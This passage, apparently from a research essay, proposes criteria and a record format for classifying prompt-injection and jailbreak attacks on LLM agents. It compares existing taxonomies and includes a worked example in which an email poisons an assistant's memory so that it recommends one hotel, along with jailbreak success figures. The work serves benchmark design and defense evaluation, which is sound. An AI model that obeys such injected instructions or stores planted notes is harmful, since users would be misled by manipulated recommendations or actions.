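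Some of the errors they discuss are disagreements about convention. In one case, the attacker tells an agent to act whenever the answer to a question is −1, and then asks for 0 − 1. A model labeled the attack conditional because of the word "whenever". Under Chang and colleagues' rule it is unconditional, because the attack itself meets the condition. In another case, a user asks an assistant to pay a bill and the attacker asks for a different payment. The model labeled the two requests as the same topic, but the reference label is that they are different.

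These results can't be ranked because the studies differ in the attacks, the number of choices, the measures, and the kinds of labelers compared. A fair comparison would have the same group of outsiders label the same attacks under each scheme, with equal training time on each, and would report agreement for each field. Even then, a coarse scheme could show higher agreement because its broader categories are easier to apply.

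### Seven criteria

The following criteria are a synthesis and don't come from any single source. Each responds to a problem described in earlier sections.

| Criterion | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Each field records one property | Rossi and colleagues sort direct injections by wording and indirect ones mostly by delivery, so an encoded instruction in an email loses one of these facts |
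| An attack can have several labels | GCG is a search method whose output is obfuscated text, usually for a jailbreak |
| The record includes the attacker's position and timing | B and C can both be "prompt injection", though the user is the attacker in B and the victim in C |
| Every field allows "unknown" | AgentDojo doesn't specify which sources its agents trust |
| Several people have tested the labels | Biswas treats the deepset dataset as direct injection, while Fomin treats it as a mixture |
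| A crosswalk connects the labels to older schemes | Papers use 29 names for GCG |
| Every change has a version number | "LLM04" refers to different risks in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists |

None of the three schemes that researchers have used to audit benchmarks meets all seven:

| Criterion | Iyer and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One property per field | Partly: technique columns mix wording, medium and channel | Yes | Yes |
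| Several labels | No: one cell per attack | Yes | Partly: nine labels, but one value for each |
| Position and timing | Partly: a column for outside text | Partly: channel kept as separate metadata | Partly: trust in the source and lasting changes, for indirect injection only |
| "Unknown" | No | No, though most labels need only the text | Yes |
| Tested agreement | Yes, from a shared starting label | Partly: one human labeler | Partly: models against human labels |
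| Crosswalk | Partly: alternative names for attacks | Yes: 44 schemes | No |
| Versioned changes | Partly: released as files that others can extend | Partly: rules for changing classes | Partly: conditions for new properties |

Several labels have a "partly" because of how Chang and colleagues classify attacks that alter both an agent's actions and the content of its answers. They label such an attack only by its effect on actions, so a defender who blocks the extra action might not realize that the answer is also false.

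Iyer and colleagues' work shows why even small changes need version numbers. They used a language model to sort attacks using 505 end points, then added two more and placed those in the grid by hand, so the model could not have assigned any attacks to them. The effect is tiny, but anyone comparing counts later would need to know about it.

Hong and colleagues' taxonomy handles multiple labels well because one attack can belong to several subcategories. Its main division, between attackers who can see inside a model and those who can't, only partly describes an attacker's position. Among the standards, ATLAS has dated versions and OWASP's list links to other schemes, but neither is designed to record individual test attacks.

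A crosswalk also has to compare definitions, because two taxonomies can use similar terms yet label the same attack in opposite ways. PIAtlas classifies an instruction written in invisible Unicode characters as obfuscation. Chang and colleagues label such an attack "hidden" but "directly interpretable", since a person could read the text once it was revealed. A crosswalk that equated obfuscation with their category for text that needs decoding would misclassify this attack.

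### A record for case D

Suppose that in case D the email asks openly, in plain English, for the assistant to remember to recommend one hotel. A record that meets the criteria could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scheme version | 1.0 |
| Who wrote the text | A stranger |
| What else the attacker can access | Nothing: no chat with the assistant, and no access to the model or its training data |
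| Channel | Email |
| Does the system trust this source? | Unknown |
| When the attacker acts | While the assistant is in use |
| When the effect appears | In later sessions, once the assistant loads the note |
| What changes | Stored data: a saved note |
| Stated condition | None |
| What ends the effect | Deleting the note and any copies |
| Whose instructions it interferes with | The user's |
| Wording | A plain instruction |
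| Can the user see it? | Yes in the email; unknown for the saved note |
| Intended result | Recommendations for one hotel |
| Observed result | Not tested |
| Names in other schemes | Indirect prompt injection (NIST, MITRE); memory poisoning (Chu, Lin and colleagues); agent modifying (Chang and colleagues) |

Researchers can use this record without agreeing on what "poisoning" means. One who reserves the word for training data can see that D changes only a saved note and exclude it, while another who applies the word to anything a system stores can count it. Both can cite the same field to explain their choice.

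The unknown entries also matter when testing a defense that restricts untrusted sources. Such a defense could at least stop the email from triggering a sensitive action if the system treats strangers' emails as untrusted, but it would do nothing if the system trusts all email. A tester would have to find out which applies before using the case to evaluate the defense.

The observed result needs two entries, one for whether the assistant saved the note and one for whether the note changed a later recommendation. Dash and colleagues found large gaps between the rates of these two outcomes, so a single entry for success would not show which step a defense had blocked.

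### A reporting form for benchmarks

A benchmark's users need a summary as well as the individual records. Chang and colleagues ask benchmark designers to report coverage of each property, which properties occur together, which they can't determine and what they deliberately exclude. Damianakis and Psounis want the share of templates in each of their classes reported. The form below adds to these the experimental details that Hong and colleagues record. Its entries describe an invented benchmark for email assistants.

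| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy and version | The fields above, version 1.0 |
| What the benchmark includes | Instructions in emails from strangers |
| What it leaves out | Typed attacks, attacks on training, false statements without instructions |
| Size | 30 attack texts × 20 user tasks = 600 cases |
| Coverage | 24 texts seek an immediate action, 6 save a note; trust in the source is unknown for all |
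| Missing combinations | No encoded text saves a note |
| Attacker's effort | One attempt per case; the attacker hasn't seen the defense |
| Success | The unwanted action, or a changed recommendation in a later session, according to the system's logs |
| Model and defense | Names, versions, settings and test date |
| Results without an attack or without the defense | User tasks completed, and attack success on the unprotected assistant |
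| Results by group | Immediate actions: 12 of 480 (2.5%); saved notes: 54 of 120 (45%) |

The overall success rate is 66 of 600, or 11%, which is far from the rate for either group. Someone choosing a defense for an assistant without memory would care about the 2.5% rate, while the 45% rate would be a serious problem for someone whose assistant saves notes. The size entry also shows that the 120 cases with saved notes use only six different texts, so the 45% is weak evidence of how the defense would handle a new one.

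Results without an attack matter because an attack can make a model look safer. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the small model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of plain harmful requests, but to an average of only 24.8% across 16 black-box jailbreaks. The model sometimes failed to understand requests disguised as code or as pictures made of characters. Without the first figure, a reader might attribute the second to good safety training.

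A developer of a defense could fill in a similar form that also states which attacks the defense is meant to stop and at what point it intervenes. Chang and colleagues include both items in their checklist for defense developers. A company could then compare the answers with the attacks its own system faces.

### Objections to a shared scheme

LLM security changes every month as attackers find new tools to exploit, so a fixed list of categories would soon look outdated. A standard record can accommodate much of this change with new values in its existing fields. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, describe poisoned tool descriptions, memory attacks and messages between agents as new channels for familiar kinds of text. In a record like the one for D, each would need only a new entry under "channel".

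A new medium or a new way for attacks to spread might need its own field, and older records wouldn't contain the information to fill it in. Version numbers and "unknown" entries would at least make the gap visible, and keeping the full attack text would let later researchers add some labels. A taxonomy should also have a provisional label, so that researchers can record an attack seen only once without waiting for two more examples.

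Splitting a category can be safer than redefining it. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing their six most overloaded end points, including the one for altered images. They expect nearly all the new end points to stay in the same grid cell as the end point they came from, so most comparisons between cells would still be valid.

Keeping records costs money, but labeling by language model is cheap. Chang and colleagues estimate that labeling their 1,049 cases cost between $0.91 and $25.95 in total, depending on the model. At the same prices per case, labeling all 208,095 attacks that they count in LLMail-Inject would cost roughly $180 to $5,100, before any human checks.

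Finding missing facts takes much more work. A language model can't determine from an email whether the company trusts its sender, and testers may no longer be able to ask the people who built an old benchmark. Designers can easily record such facts at the start, and many of them need only one entry for the whole benchmark. If they don't, someone has to sort out the records later, as Iyer and colleagues did by hand with attack names.

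Small research teams that find sixteen fields a burden could start with the attacker's position, the channel, the timing, the intended result and the full text, and mark the rest as unknown. Those five fields would be enough to separate cases B, C and D.

The hardest objection is that developers will train their models on the listed categories and neglect everything else. Such schemes are partly intended for this training. Damianakis and Psounis say the main purpose of PIAtlas is to help researchers generate attacks from every class and train models to resist them. A model that learned to resist all six classes in general would be safer, but a model might learn only a few standard wordings from each class and still get a full score for coverage.

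Their own data gives some reason to worry, because it suggests that two benchmarks can cover the same category with very different texts. They used software to group templates by textual similarity, instructing it to focus on how each attack was built. Pairs of templates from different benchmarks that used exactly the same set of techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark's wording evidently had a strong effect on the grouping. This doesn't measure whether training on one benchmark protects against another.

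Test designers can counter this by keeping some attack texts private, replacing them regularly and letting attackers adapt to the defense. Chang and colleagues' generator is one source of new cases. They also ran the 40 rewritten AgentDojo cases on two older models, and attack success without a defense rose from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0% to 45% on GPT-4o mini. The earlier caveats about the rewriting still apply, but a developer who had trained only on the original 40 would have had no warning of the attacks that succeeded. Testers could also leave a whole category out of the training data and report its results separately to show whether a defense had learned anything beyond the list.
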